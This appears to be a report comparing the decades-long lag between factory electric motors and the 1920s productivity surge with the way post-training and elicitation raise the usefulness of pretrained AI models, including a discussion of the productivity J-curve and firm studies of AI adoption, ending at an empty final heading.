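# Late Payoffs from Complementary Inventions: Past Technologies and AI Post-Training

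## What is being compared, and why does it matter?

A late payoff is a rise in a technology's usable value that comes well after the technology itself, because of later inventions or new ways of working. The standard example is the electric motor. American factory owners began installing motors in the nineteenth century, often adding them to plants laid out for steam, and gained little for decades. The large gains came in the 1920s, when firms built new single-storey factories in which each machine had its own motor.

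Language models may be a modern parallel. After its first and longest round of training, a model can continue almost any text, but it is awkward to use because it may respond to a question with more questions instead of an answer. Such models became widely useful only after developers trained them further to follow instructions and work through problems. If the parallel is sound, AI could become much more useful without anyone building a bigger model, and forecasters who track only the size and cost of training runs would miss that improvement.

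### Core technologies and what people build around them

In the factory story, the motor is the core technology, the basic invention whose value is at issue. The new factory layout is a complementary innovation, a later invention or reorganisation that makes the core technology more useful. Economists look for the result in total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined. A factory that ships a tenth more goods with the same workers and machines has raised its total factor productivity by a tenth. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) estimate that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than one percent a year for about three decades, and by more than five percent a year between 1919 and 1929.

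Electricity is also the usual example of a general purpose technology, one that is widely used, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Economists have applied the label broadly, to the waterwheel, the railway, the laser, the internet and even mass production. David and Wright worried that history might be too short for so many separate revolutions. So calling AI a general purpose technology, as many people do, does little to show whether it will follow the path of the electric motor.

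The mechanism matters more here than the label "general purpose technology." *General Purpose Technologies: "Engines of Growth?"*, a 1992 working paper by Bresnahan and Trajtenberg that the *Journal of Econometrics* published in 1995, observes that most such technologies open up opportunities rather than supply finished solutions. An advance in the core technology makes its users' research and development more productive, a relationship the paper calls innovational complementarity. Electric motors, for example, cut energy costs, but flexible electric power also let engineers design better factories, so work on factory layout yielded more than it had with steam-driven shafts. Similarly, makers of electronic goods built their own advances around improving chips.

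As a simplified model, let value be z × t, where z is the quality of the core technology and t is the quality of what users have built around it. If z improves from 1 to 10 while t stays at 0.1, value rises only from 0.1 to 1. When users later raise t to 1, value rises from 1 to 10, a gain of 9. With the old core technology, the same work would have added only 0.9. Anyone charting value alone would date the main advance to the users' work, though most of that gain depended on a much earlier improvement in the core technology.

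Complementarity delays the payoff from a core technology only if complements take time to accumulate. If users responded at once, value would rise in step with the core technology. In the growth model of *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, each new generation of a general purpose technology prompts investment in complementary inputs, and the economy benefits only after enough compatible inputs exist. In the model, output and productivity grow slowly or even fall until then, and grow faster afterward.

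### Pretraining, post-training and elicitation

The candidate for core technology in AI is the pretrained model. Pretraining is the first and traditionally most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text or other data. Given the first half of a news story, a pretrained model can write a plausible second half. Developers track this stage with pretraining loss, a score for how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. For some years, most of the progress came from pretraining. OpenAI scaled it up by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*.

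Post-training is any training that comes after pretraining, such as instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever scored well. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and be helpful assistants, and notes that pretraining loss does not depend on it. For InstructGPT, an early example of post-training, OpenAI trained a pretrained model on examples of people following instructions, then trained it to give answers that a second model predicted people would prefer. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated that this took about 0.3% of the computation used for pretraining. InstructGPT was far better than the original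 model at following instructions but no better on many standard language tests.

Elicitation means making more use of a model's existing ability through prompts, tools, surrounding software or light training. The simplest example is asking a model to reason step by step, which improves its answers without changing the model. Davidson and colleagues call all of this "post-training enhancements", including prompts that involve no training, but this report uses "post-training" in a narrower sense.

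The line between post-training and elicitation is unclear, and the strength of the analogy depends on where it falls. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) discusses the suggestion that reinforcement learning mostly elicits abilities the pretrained model already had, and whether its gains would then soon run out. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, seems to hold a similar view in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), where he describes the variety of methods in modern AI as mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. On this view, post-training looks like the new factory layout, which got more out of the motor without making it stronger. If reinforcement learning adds abilities the pretrained model lacked, it looks more like a better motor, and the analogy weakens.

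### Smooth inputs, smooth capability

Forecasters care about this because of a common argument for expecting AI to improve steadily. Its premise, as TIME put it in 2023, is that compute (the amount of calculation that goes into training), data and algorithms predictably drive progress in AI capabilities. Compute and spending tend to grow without sudden leaps because money, chips and power stations take time to assemble. If capability follows them in a regular way, it should grow about as smoothly.

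Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turned a version of this into a derivation. Their measure of capability, Y, is the time horizon that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses: the length of software task, in terms of how long a person would need, that an AI agent completes half the time. They begin with

Y = F(A × C)

where C is training compute and A is a multiplier for better algorithms. Researchers often call the product "effective compute", as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains; a developer whose methods become twice as efficient has, in effect, twice the computing budget. A second equation governs the algorithms:

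dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is the compute that goes into experiments, and λ and β are positive constants. More experiments bring faster progress, while ideas may get harder to find as A rises. After a while the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experiments each take a fixed share of total compute, the two equations combine into

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of total compute

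where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by one percent. Time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and from this Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ is constant. Halve the growth rate of compute, and the growth rate of the time horizon halves too.

They checked the constant γ on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but share nearly the same training methods. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose roughly linearly with compute over about four orders of magnitude, and a shared slope fitted the 30 data points well (R² = 0.906, where 1 is a perfect fit). They did not consider this decisive because there were only two families and some levelling off at the top.

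Post-training enters through A, the part of the derivation that is weakest for the present purpose. An equation of this form lets A rise quickly but never jump, and it ties the pace to experimental compute, so it cannot represent a cheap technique that multiplied A by five overnight. Whitfill and colleagues estimate algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year, so a fivefold gain would equal about fifteen months of progress at once. Gains of that size are plausible, because most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, though only on the tests that suited them.

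Spending can be a poor guide for the same reason. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, discussed projections in which a billion-dollar version of a model would pass about 80% of a test and a trillion-dollar version about 90%. Record pass rates had already exceeded both figures because people had found more inventive ways to use existing models.

A could still grow smoothly if dozens of modest techniques arrived month after month, even if each caused a small jump. The trend from 2019 to 2025 looks steady even though it includes years of post-training. Becker writes in *Straight lines on graphs* that most people are suspicious of extrapolations of such trends at first, but come to accept them after seeing them prove more accurate than their own guesses.

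There is also an economic argument, which Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* attributes to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Whoever can build something impressive today could probably have built a slightly worse version a little earlier, and that version would have been worth having. Late payoffs don't fit this argument well. An electric motor turning a factory's old shafts was the worse version of the electrified factory, and it did little for productivity. When value depends on several parts working together, having most of the parts may provide much less than most of the value.

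The same gap can open between a smooth measure of the core technology and what people can do with it. OpenAI published its pretraining losses in November 2026, and they differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concluded that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The core technology in AI is therefore improving while developers are still adding complements to it, which makes it hard to credit any given gain to one or the other.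 Gains in the factory case are also hard to attribute, since electricity became much cheaper shortly before the surge of the 1920s.

Few organisations could pay for the computation behind GPT-4's training, which Davidson and colleagues put at around $50 million, but many can afford to improve a model that already exists. A developer who tests a model before release measures only what it can do with the techniques available at the time. Davidson and colleagues suggested a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start below the level of capability thought dangerous, to leave room for later improvements. How large the buffer should be depends on how much value future complements could add, and how quickly.

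### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who use the electric motor's history to predict AI's future tend not to distinguish three claims: that late payoffs occur, that they arrive suddenly, and that AI will have them.

The motor shows that late payoffs occur, but not that they are common. It is only one case, and a technology famous for its delay is a poor sample of technologies in general.

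A payoff can come forty years late and still arrive gradually. Productivity growth in American manufacturing rose abruptly after the First World War, but the resulting gain of about 76% in total factor productivity took a decade to build up. This was a slope change, a lasting rise in the rate of progress, rather than a step, a sudden rise in level. The difference matters to anyone trying to prepare, because a slope change leaves time to notice and respond, and a step may not.

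In 1999, when people were asking why computers had done so little for productivity, David and Wright thought the history of electrification could fairly show that it was too early to be disappointed. They did not think it could show that a surge must come, or that computers would spread along the same curve as the dynamo. The same caution applies to AI post-training. Factory owners waited partly because they had serviceable buildings that it did not pay to replace, but a developer with a new training method has no such buildings to replace. Complements that arrive so easily might make a payoff sudden, or they might keep one from ever building up.

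Two questions remain. The first is whether post-training does for a pretrained model what the new layout did for the motor. The second is whether records of past jumps would show late payoffs at all. The research group AI Impacts has compiled such a record, in which a jump is a data point more than ten years ahead of the previous trend. Someone who had charted only the power of electric motors might have seen a smooth trend through the 1920s and found no jump to record.

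## Why did electric motors take forty years to transform factories?

The forty years run from about 1883, when an American factory probably first drove machinery with an electric motor, to the productivity surge of the 1920s. Motors worked well enough for most of that time, but it took longer to supply factories with cheap electricity and to remove the shafts and belts that carried power from a single engine to every machine in the building. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces the change through the engineering journals of the period and distinguishes four arrangements for driving machines.

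### From one engine to a motor on every machine

Under direct drive, the system that electricity eventually replaced, one steam engine or water wheel powered every machine in the factory. It turned the line shafts, metal rods about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts linked these to shorter countershafts, and more belts ran from the countershafts to the machines. Machines therefore stood in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. The whole network turned all day even if only a few machines were busy, and turning it used between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. When the engine or a line shaft broke, work stopped in a whole room or the whole factory.

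Electric line shaft drive replaced the steam engine with a motor and left the rest of the factory unchanged. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, the motors stood in the basement near the engines they had replaced, and one of them drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. The mill benefited because it could now draw power from a dam upriver. Small workshops also saved money, because small steam engines were inefficient, but in large plants steam usually remained cheaper. Devine points out that owners did not feel they were forcing a new technology into an old framework. They already had the shafts and knew what was wrong with them, and a motor improved matters while changing only the power source.

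Group drive gave each cluster of machines its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, probably the first large example, had 43 motors spread over perhaps 40 shops. A manager could switch off a department that had no work, and a breakdown stopped only the machines on one shaft. Shafts could also point in any direction. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, which would have been very awkward to power by belts from a central engine. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent. But fuel for power was only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of a finished product, so the saving came to less than one percent of total costs.

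Unit drive put a motor on each machine and did away with the shafts. Machines could now be arranged in the order of the work. Without belts and shafts overhead, cranes could travel anywhere in the plant and skylights could let in more light. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same floor area. Buildings could be lighter because they no longer had to support heavy shafting, and David and Wright connect this with the move to single-storey factories. A long single floor would have needed long shafts, which lost power to friction, whereas wires carried it with little loss. An owner could also alter or repair one section while the others kept running.

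Group drive had already delivered some of these benefits, because a breakdown stopped only one group of machines and the shafts put fewer constraints on the building's shape. But only unit drive allowed complete freedom of layout. With group drive, the machines in each group still had to line up under a shaft, and the shaft hung where a crane would have to pass.

Giving each machine its own motor cost more than group drive. Each motor had to handle its machine's peak load, so a plant needed five to seven times as much motor capacity. Buyers often thought the expense worthwhile. F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised factory reports in 1901 and said that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times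 as much power as shafts and belts. These accounts come from enthusiasts at engineering meetings, which owners with disappointing results had less reason to attend.

### When the gains reached the statistics

Electric motors made up less than 5 percent of the capacity for driving factory machinery in 1899, about 25 percent in 1909, just over 53 percent in 1919 and about 78 percent in 1929. These figures count every motor, including those that turned old line shafts. Nobody collected comprehensive figures on unit drive (one motor per machine), so Devine inferred from technical debates, machine-tool design and the growth of electric utilities that it became the usual form only after the First World War. The familiar adoption curve therefore shows the spread of motors, the core technology, but not of unit drive, the complement that mattered most.

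The best-known productivity figures for the period come from the economist John Kendrick, who published them in 1961. Devine reprints his indexes for manufacturing, with 1879 set to 100:

| Year | Output per hour of labour | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1879 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 1889 | 126.8 | 77.5 |
| 1899 | 146.2 | 69.9 |
| 1909 | 166.5 | 59.4 |
| 1919 | 186.6 | 48.9 |
| 1929 | 321.5 | 74.5 |

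Labour productivity rose by 12 percent between 1909 and 1919, and by 72 percent in the next ten years. More strikingly, manufacturers' output per unit of capital rose by half in the 1920s after falling for forty years. Total output grew by 64 percent in the 1920s, while hours worked fell by 5 percent and capital grew by only 8 percent. Electrification could plausibly have caused this, since a factory without shafts needs less equipment and a lighter building, and materials move through it faster. David and Wright found that capital per unit of output fell in 15 of 17 industry groups during the 1920s, after rising in all 17 between 1899 and 1909.

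Their figure of 76 percent for the decade's rise in total factor productivity, also from Kendrick's work, looks slightly high. Total factor productivity is a weighted average of the two columns in the table, so its gain should lie between 52 and 72 percent. Giving capital a weight of about a quarter yields 67 percent, which is still a very large rise and agrees with the rate of 5.3 percent a year that David and Wright quote in a footnote.

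The speed-up was also broad. Productivity growth rose in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which points to a common cause rather than luck in a few industries. It was also more than a rebound from the war, because the trend growth of labour productivity was 1.5 percent a year from 1899 to 1914 and 5.1 percent from 1919 to 1929. Growth then slowed, with total factor productivity in manufacturing rising by about 2 percent a year from 1929 to 1937, well below the 1920s rate but still far above the 0.7 percent of 1889 to 1909.

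### What factory owners were waiting for

Factories had to wait partly because suitable motors did not yet exist. The first reliable motors of more than one horsepower appeared in 1885. Nikola Tesla invented an alternating-current motor in 1888, and Westinghouse began selling it four years later. Tesla's motor was cheaper and simpler than earlier ones and did not throw sparks, but its speed was hard to vary, which made it unsuitable for many machines until factories began to use more specialised tools.

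The machines were another obstacle because toolmakers built them with pulleys for belts. By 1904, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30 percent of their range for unit drive. One engineer complained that year that there would be no permanent advance until toolmakers completely redesigned their machines around the motor. A 1928 textbook still described this as only a trend.

Engineers also took time to learn how best to use electric motors. In the 1890s most advised against giving any but the largest machines their own motors. In 1926 a General Electric engineer still thought it difficult to choose between group and unit drive without knowing all the operating conditions. Installing motors did not automatically bring gains. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company found it worthwhile to lend motors to manufacturers and do the engineering for free.

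Cheap power arrived later than most of the hardware. In 1909 factories generated their own electricity for 64 percent of their motor capacity, so going electric often meant buying a power station as well as motors. By 1919 utilities supplied 57 percent. Steam turbines had made large power stations much cheaper to run than small ones, and alternating current could carry their output over long distances. David and Wright say factory electrification gained real momentum after 1914–1917, when utilities' rates fell substantially in real terms. They partly credit state regulation, which freed utilities from the control of individual towns and let them build regional networks.

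David and Wright attribute most of the slow pace before the 1920s to old factories that were still serviceable. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, tested this with North Carolina's official reports on 714 cotton mills between 1905 and 1926. The share of mills using electricity rose from 5 percent to 83 percent over that period. New mills adopted it sooner than established ones, and after 1915 the large majority opened with it. Of the 136 mills that entered after 1919, only 19 did not use electricity. Three of those had bought an existing factory, and five were in towns where no other mill had electricity.

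Looking at new mills helps separate the delay caused by waiting for old capital to wear out from delays with other causes. A new mill had no existing shafts to protect, so if its owner chose steam, the reason must have been the supply of power, the available designs, cost or ignorance. In North Carolina, electricity became the near-automatic choice for new mills only around 1915, about thirty years after the first factory motors. Old buildings cannot explain that part of the delay, but they explain much more of what followed, when established mills kept running on steam and water while new ones opened with motors.

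Britain had plenty of old factories, but its power supply developed late, and it built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933. By the end of the 1930s, British manufacturing was about as electrified as American manufacturing. David and Wright argue that Britain caught up quickly because, as a follower, it could adopt a developed technology without repeating the pioneer's mistakes. If they are right, Britain's experience suggests that old capital delayed electrification less than the lack of power and know-how did.

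If electric drive raised output by anything like 20 percent, a power bill of up to 3 percent of costs should have deterred very few owners. Damron says that his own estimates of the gains make the delay more puzzling. He found that factories within 30 km of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to electrify than those more than 70 km away. Corporations were also more likely to electrify than partnerships or sole owners, though this mostly reflected differences in capital. Both findings suggest that the initial outlay was a bigger obstacle than the price of running the motors, especially for owners with no utility nearby. The typical gain may also have been well below what Crocker's informants reported.

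### How much of the surge came from electricity?

David and Wright describe the transformation of factories in the 1920s as the result of two largely independent developments, electrification and a change in the labour market. More than a million Europeans a year had emigrated to the United States in the decade before 1914. The war interrupted this, and legislation then ended it. After 1920, industrial workers' real hourly wages were 50 to 70 percent higher than ten years before. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. Investment conditions were also good, which mattered because building a new factory was the best way to get the full benefit of unit drive.

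These causes are hard to separate because they probably reinforced one another. Expensive labour gave firms more reason to reduce the work of carrying materials around, which the new layouts did. David and Wright found that industries with faster growth in output per worker also had faster growth in output per unit of capital. If firms had simply been replacing workers with machines, the industries with the fastest growth in output per worker should have had the slowest growth in output per unit of capital.

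The British case suggests that electricity and higher wages together were not enough. Real wages jumped there too, and factories electrified, but total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by only 1.9 percent a year between 1924 and 1937. That was triple its pre-war rate but less than half the American rate of the 1920s. To explain the gap, David and Wright point to American managers' long experience of high wages and to the spread of high schools, whose graduates could learn new routines quickly. Britain also lost export markets and had an overvalued currency, which may explain part of the gap.

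Damron reports that in growth-accounting studies, including Paul David's 1990 article comparing the dynamo with the computer, electrification accounts for between a quarter and half of the growth in manufacturing's total factor productivity from 1919 to 1929.

Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, revised Kendrick's estimates by adding industries he had left out and allowing for the rapid rise in workers' schooling. They estimate that total factor productivity in the private economy grew by 1.3 percent a year from 1899 to 1941, compared with his 1.7 percent, because they attribute some of the growth in his residual to better-educated workers. The published version, Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2019), *The sources of growth in a technologically progressive economy*, also puts growth below earlier estimates. Manufacturing still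 had its fastest growth in the 1920s.

Productivity growth accelerated most in the manufacturing industries that added the most electric motor capacity per hour of labour. This relationship implied that electrification added 0.16 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the private economy through its effects on manufacturing. Productivity gains in the electrical industries themselves added another 0.07 points. The total of 0.23 points is about 14 percent of the private economy's productivity growth of 1.63 percent a year in the 1920s.

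That percentage is not directly comparable with the range of a quarter to half, which covers only manufacturing. Manufacturing produced roughly 70 to 75 percent of the decade's productivity growth, so even if all 0.23 points came from manufacturing, electricity would account for about a fifth of manufacturing's productivity growth.

This estimate may be too low, because comparing industries shows only those effects of electricity that differed between them. If new layouts raised productivity by a similar amount nearly everywhere, that shared gain would be attributed to something else. David and Wright did observe a gain spread across nearly all industries. Bakker and colleagues themselves advise caution about the estimate, since there is no agreed way to measure such spillovers.

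In Damron's data, a mill's total factor productivity rose by about 9 percent when it electrified, relative to mills that did not. Mills that ran entirely on electricity were about 11 percent more productive than mills without it, while those that combined it with steam or water were only about 3 percent more productive, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. This fits the explanation that adding motors to old plants brought little benefit. However, the figures for full and partial electrification compare different mills, and the better-run mills may have been the ones that converted fully.

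If every American factory had gone from steam to full electric drive during the 1920s and gained as much as these mills, productivity would have risen by about 11 percent. It actually rose by two thirds or more, while electricity's share of factory drive rose by only 25 percentage points. Cotton mills may be a poor guide, because Damron found larger gains in other industries and he cannot identify mills that moved from group to unit drive in his data. But for electricity to be the main cause of the productivity growth, better layouts in factories that already had electricity would have to account for much of this large gap.

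The most direct challenge to the usual history is *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020), which found evidence that electricity was already raising factory productivity by 1900. It used census data on 142 industries in 134 urban areas between 1890 and 1940, and compared counties within 70 km of a large hydroelectric plant, where electricity was cheaper, with counties farther away. If electricity raised productivity, being near a plant should have helped industries that needed a lot of power more than those that needed little. By 1900, being near a plant raised labour productivity by 4 percent in an industry with high power needs (at the 75th percentile) relative to one with low needs (at the 25th). The gap reached about 11 percent by 1920 and stayed there until 1940. There was no sign of it in 1880, before factories had motors.

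When Fiszbein and colleagues ignored location and compared industries across the country, the long lag returned, with gains visible only in 1930. They conclude that the main barrier was the price of electricity, or the lack of any supply, and that the need to reorganise production held factories back much less than earlier historians thought. Factories did reorganise, but it did not take them forty years. Within about ten years of electricity's arrival, the favoured industries were using more capital per worker and employing people in a wider range of occupations.

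The study's evidence on timing is more convincing than its estimate of the size of the effect. Taken at face value, the results for 1920 imply that one percent more electric power per unit of output raised labour productivity by 1.5 percent. That cannot have held generally, because electric power per worker in the average industry had grown about a hundredfold between 1890 and 1910. The study also provides little evidence about the 1920s productivity surge, because its design removes any change that affected all counties or all industries alike, and the gap it measures had stopped growing by 1920, just as national productivity began to rise rapidly. Whatever raised manufacturing productivity in the 1920s seems to have raised it by similar amounts in favoured and unfavoured places.

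Still, the result implies that much of the apparent forty-year lag was a delay in installing motors rather than in benefiting from them. The national figures average over places with cheap power, where gains came within a decade or two of the first motors, and places without it, where motors were not yet worth installing.

Some of the disagreement over electricity's share comes from how improvements are classified. David and Wright count Ford's assembly line, mechanical handling of materials and continuous chemical processing as part of electrification, although the first two did not strictly require it. Bakker and colleagues credit American growth mainly to an economy that was good at developing new methods and discarding old ones, which would include many of the same improvements. When a gain depends on two things together, there is no uniquely correct way to divide the credit. Unit drive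 was impossible without motors, so electricity could be credited with the entire gain from the new layouts. It could also be credited with hardly any, because adding another motor to a mill that kept its old shafts would have achieved almost nothing.

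## What does the productivity J-curve show, and is AI on it?

Redesigning a factory takes time that managers, engineers and workers could have spent making goods. National accounts record their wages as a cost but mostly leave out what the redesign produces, because a better floor plan or a retrained crew never goes on sale. Economists call such assets intangible. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) showed that this omission makes productivity look lower than it is while firms are building the assets, then higher than it is once the assets help make goods that statisticians do count. A chart of the error over time dips and then rises, roughly like the letter J.

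Some of what looks like a late payoff may therefore come from bookkeeping. How much depends on how large the hidden investment was.

### How the accounts produce a dip and then a surge

A firm might turn 100 units of labour and capital into 100 units of goods, for a measured productivity of 1.00. If it diverts 10 units of input to redesigning its work for a year, it makes only 90 units of goods and its measured productivity falls to 0.90. The next year it uses all 100 units to make goods again, the new methods raise output to 110, and measured productivity rises to 1.10.

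Fuller accounts would treat the redesign as an output in the year the firm built it and as an input in the year the firm used it. If it was worth 10 both times, productivity never changed:

| Year | Recorded output ÷ input | Recorded productivity | Full output ÷ input | Full productivity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the redesign | 100 ÷ 100 | 1.00 | 100 ÷ 100 | 1.00 |
| Building it | 90 ÷ 100 | 0.90 | 100 ÷ 100 | 1.00 |
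| Using it | 110 ÷ 100 | 1.10 | 110 ÷ 110 | 1.00 |

Recorded productivity rises by 22 percent in the last year, although the fuller accounts show no gain in efficiency. Half of the rise, from 0.90 to 1.00, occurs because the firm stops spending effort on unrecorded work. The other half occurs because it uses an unrecorded asset.

The working-paper version, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson's *The Productivity J-Curve* (2018), gives the error for a whole economy. In slightly simplified notation it is

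measured growth − true growth = (r × U / Y) × g_U − (z × I / Y) × g_I

Growth means growth in total factor productivity, and Y is output. U is the stock of uncounted assets, such as new procedures and trained staff, and r is what a unit of that stock earns in a year. I is the quantity of these assets that firms build in a year, and z is the price per unit. The two brackets are the uncounted input and the uncounted output, each as a share of Y. g_U and g_I are the growth rates of U and I.

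When a general purpose technology is new, investment in these assets grows faster than the stock, so the second term dominates and measured growth is too low. Later, investment levels off while the stock is still growing, and measured growth is too high. In the model, the error disappears once investment and the stock grow at the same steady rate, even if firms keep building uncounted assets. Research and development is already close to that state. The working paper found large hidden assets attached to it, but because firms have invested in it steadily for so long, correcting for those assets barely changes productivity growth.

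### When a real gain remains

True productivity stays flat in the example because the redesign's value as an input equals the output it adds. If output instead rose to 130, recorded productivity would be 1.30 and the corrected figure would be 130 ÷ 110, or about 1.18, so most of the gain would be real.

The asset's lifespan matters even more. Suppose the redesign costs 10 once and adds 10 units of output every year for ten years. At an interest rate of 8 percent, a fair annual charge for using it would be about 1.5 units, not 10. Corrected productivity would be 110 ÷ 101.5, or about 1.08, so bookkeeping would account for less than a fifth of the rise above 1.00. A real gain also remains if other firms copy the new methods without paying for them.

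The J-curve can explain away a late payoff only to the extent that firms had made large investments beforehand. This limits how much of the 1920s rise in manufacturing productivity it can explain. For hidden inputs alone to account for that rise of two thirds, they would have had to contribute two thirds as much as all the recorded labour and capital, which seems very unlikely.

Even when corrected productivity stays at 1.00, the firm now makes 110 units of goods instead of 100. The correction only shows that the firm paid for the extra 10 units in advance.

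Charts of AI progress can contain a similar error. If an analyst divides a model's performance by its pretraining compute and leaves out the compute, data and staff time that went into post-training, the model will seem to use compute more efficiently than it does. A burst of spending on post-training will then look like a gain in efficiency.

The model's smooth curve may also be the wrong shape for some technologies. In a 2026 essay on AI and productivity, Syverson, one of the three economists behind the J-curve, uses the electric motor to illustrate the importance of intangible investment. A reader objected in the comments that factories gained nothing until they had rebuilt around unit drive, so productivity should stay flat and then jump. That is overstated, since group drive brought modest savings. Even if every factory did have such a threshold, national productivity would rise gradually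 because factories would cross it in different years. It would jump only if many firms crossed at about the same time.

### Measuring the hidden investment in computers

The published article estimates that US total factor productivity was 15.9 percent above the official level at the end of 2017, after adjusting for intangible assets that went with computer hardware and software. The working paper shows how to calculate such a figure.

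It starts from stock market values, because nobody records the value of the hidden assets directly. Suppose a company buys a computer for $1,000 and spends $2,000 training people to use it. Its balance sheet shows only the computer, but investors who expect the training to pay off should value the two together at about $3,000. Comparing many companies' market values with their recorded assets can therefore show roughly how much hidden investment accompanies each dollar of visible investment.

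Brynjolfsson and colleagues did this for listed American companies from 1961 to 2017. Each dollar of ordinary assets was associated with about one dollar of market value, as expected if company accounts leave nothing out. Each dollar of accumulated research and development was associated with between about $1.85 and $3, depending on which other differences between companies they controlled for.

They had no similar company data for software and hardware. Instead they relied on an earlier study by Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Yang, in which a dollar of computer capital went with about $12 of market value, with a standard error of about $4. They rounded this down to a multiplier of 10, which means nine dollars of hidden assets for every dollar on the books. For one kind of capital, the error then becomes

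true growth − measured growth = (m − 1) × s × (g_I − g_K)

where m is the multiplier, s is visible investment in that kind of capital as a share of output, g_I is the growth rate of the investment and g_K is the growth rate of the capital stock. If software investment were 2 percent of output and grew three percentage points faster than the stock of software, the accounts would miss 9 × 0.02 × 0.03, or about half a percentage point of productivity growth a year. Adding up these errors over the decades gives the gap in the level.

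The working paper estimated that software put true productivity about 18 percent above the official level at the start of 2017, and that hardware added a little over 4 percent. The combined gap, including research and development, was 22 percent at the end of 2017. The published estimate for the same date is more than a quarter lower, which gives some idea of how much the estimate depends on the modelling.

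The multiplier is the weakest part of the calculation. A company's market value can exceed its recorded assets because it has trained its staff well, but also because it has little competition or investors are too optimistic. The method treats the excess as hidden capital (or as the cost of installing new capital quickly) and assumes that markets price companies correctly. Applying the method to AI companies now would be risky, because a fall in share prices would look like a loss of capital that may never have existed.

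The correction also fails to explain the slowdown in US productivity growth after 2004, which had made it attractive. One possible explanation for the slowdown was that firms were making investments that the accounts missed, but they had made plenty of these in the earlier period too. In the working paper, measured growth in total factor productivity fell from 1.63 percent a year in 1995–2004 to 0.40 percent in 2005–2017. Corrected growth fell by more, from 2.53 percent to 0.85 percent.

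The J-curve also has no fixed length. It turns when investment slows relative to the existing stock, and the model does not predict how many years that takes. Hidden investment in software began to matter in the 1990s and was still making productivity look too low in 2017. For hardware, the accounts had already begun to overstate growth, by about 0.2 percentage points in 2016.

The working paper made an early attempt to place AI on the curve. Growth in American GDP had slowed by 0.55 percentage points between 2000–2007 and 2010–2017, which amounted to about $107 billion of missing output in 2017. Measured corporate investment in AI was between $26 billion and $39 billion in 2016. To account for the missing output, each dollar of that investment would have needed to come with $2.70 to $4.10 of hidden investment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues thought this was plausible for 2017 but not for earlier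 years, when firms were spending much less on AI.

### What happens inside firms that adopt AI

Evidence from individual firms is more informative here because it can show whether adopters do worse before they do better. The closest test is *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), by McElheran, Yang, Kroff and Brynjolfsson, which used Census Bureau data on American manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. Manufacturers that adopted AI became less productive and less profitable in the short run. Those that had adopted it before 2017 later grew faster if they survived.

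If the worst-hit adopters closed, the survivors' later growth overstates what a typical adopter could expect. The study also covered industrial AI from before ChatGPT, so its findings apply more to factories than to offices that use language models.

The dip it found was partly a real loss. Adopters accumulated more half-finished goods, and among older plants about a third of the productivity loss came from abandoning structured ways of managing production. In the accounting model, by contrast, a firm in the dip is building something valuable that the statistics don't count. Both situations produce the same curve in the data, but a firm that has disrupted its production has no uncounted asset to benefit from later.

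The economist Jason Furman, a former chair of the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, thinks American firms are now spread along the curve. He divides them into three groups, according to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* (Feng, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Some have hired people to work out how to use AI but have produced little extra output, so their productivity has fallen. Most have not yet used AI on a large scale. Perhaps a tenth have worked out how to use it and have gained a lot. Furman's description, given at a seminar, was rough, but it explains how large gains at some firms could coexist with small gains in the national figures.

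Studies of particular tasks also have mixed results. *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Frey, 2026) contrasts two of them. In customer support, an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14 percent on average, mostly by helping novices. In a randomised trial, access to AI made experienced programmers about 19 percent slower on their own open-source projects. The programmers used tools from early 2025, and coding agents have improved greatly since, so the second result is a poor guide to programming today.

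### Has the harvest begun?

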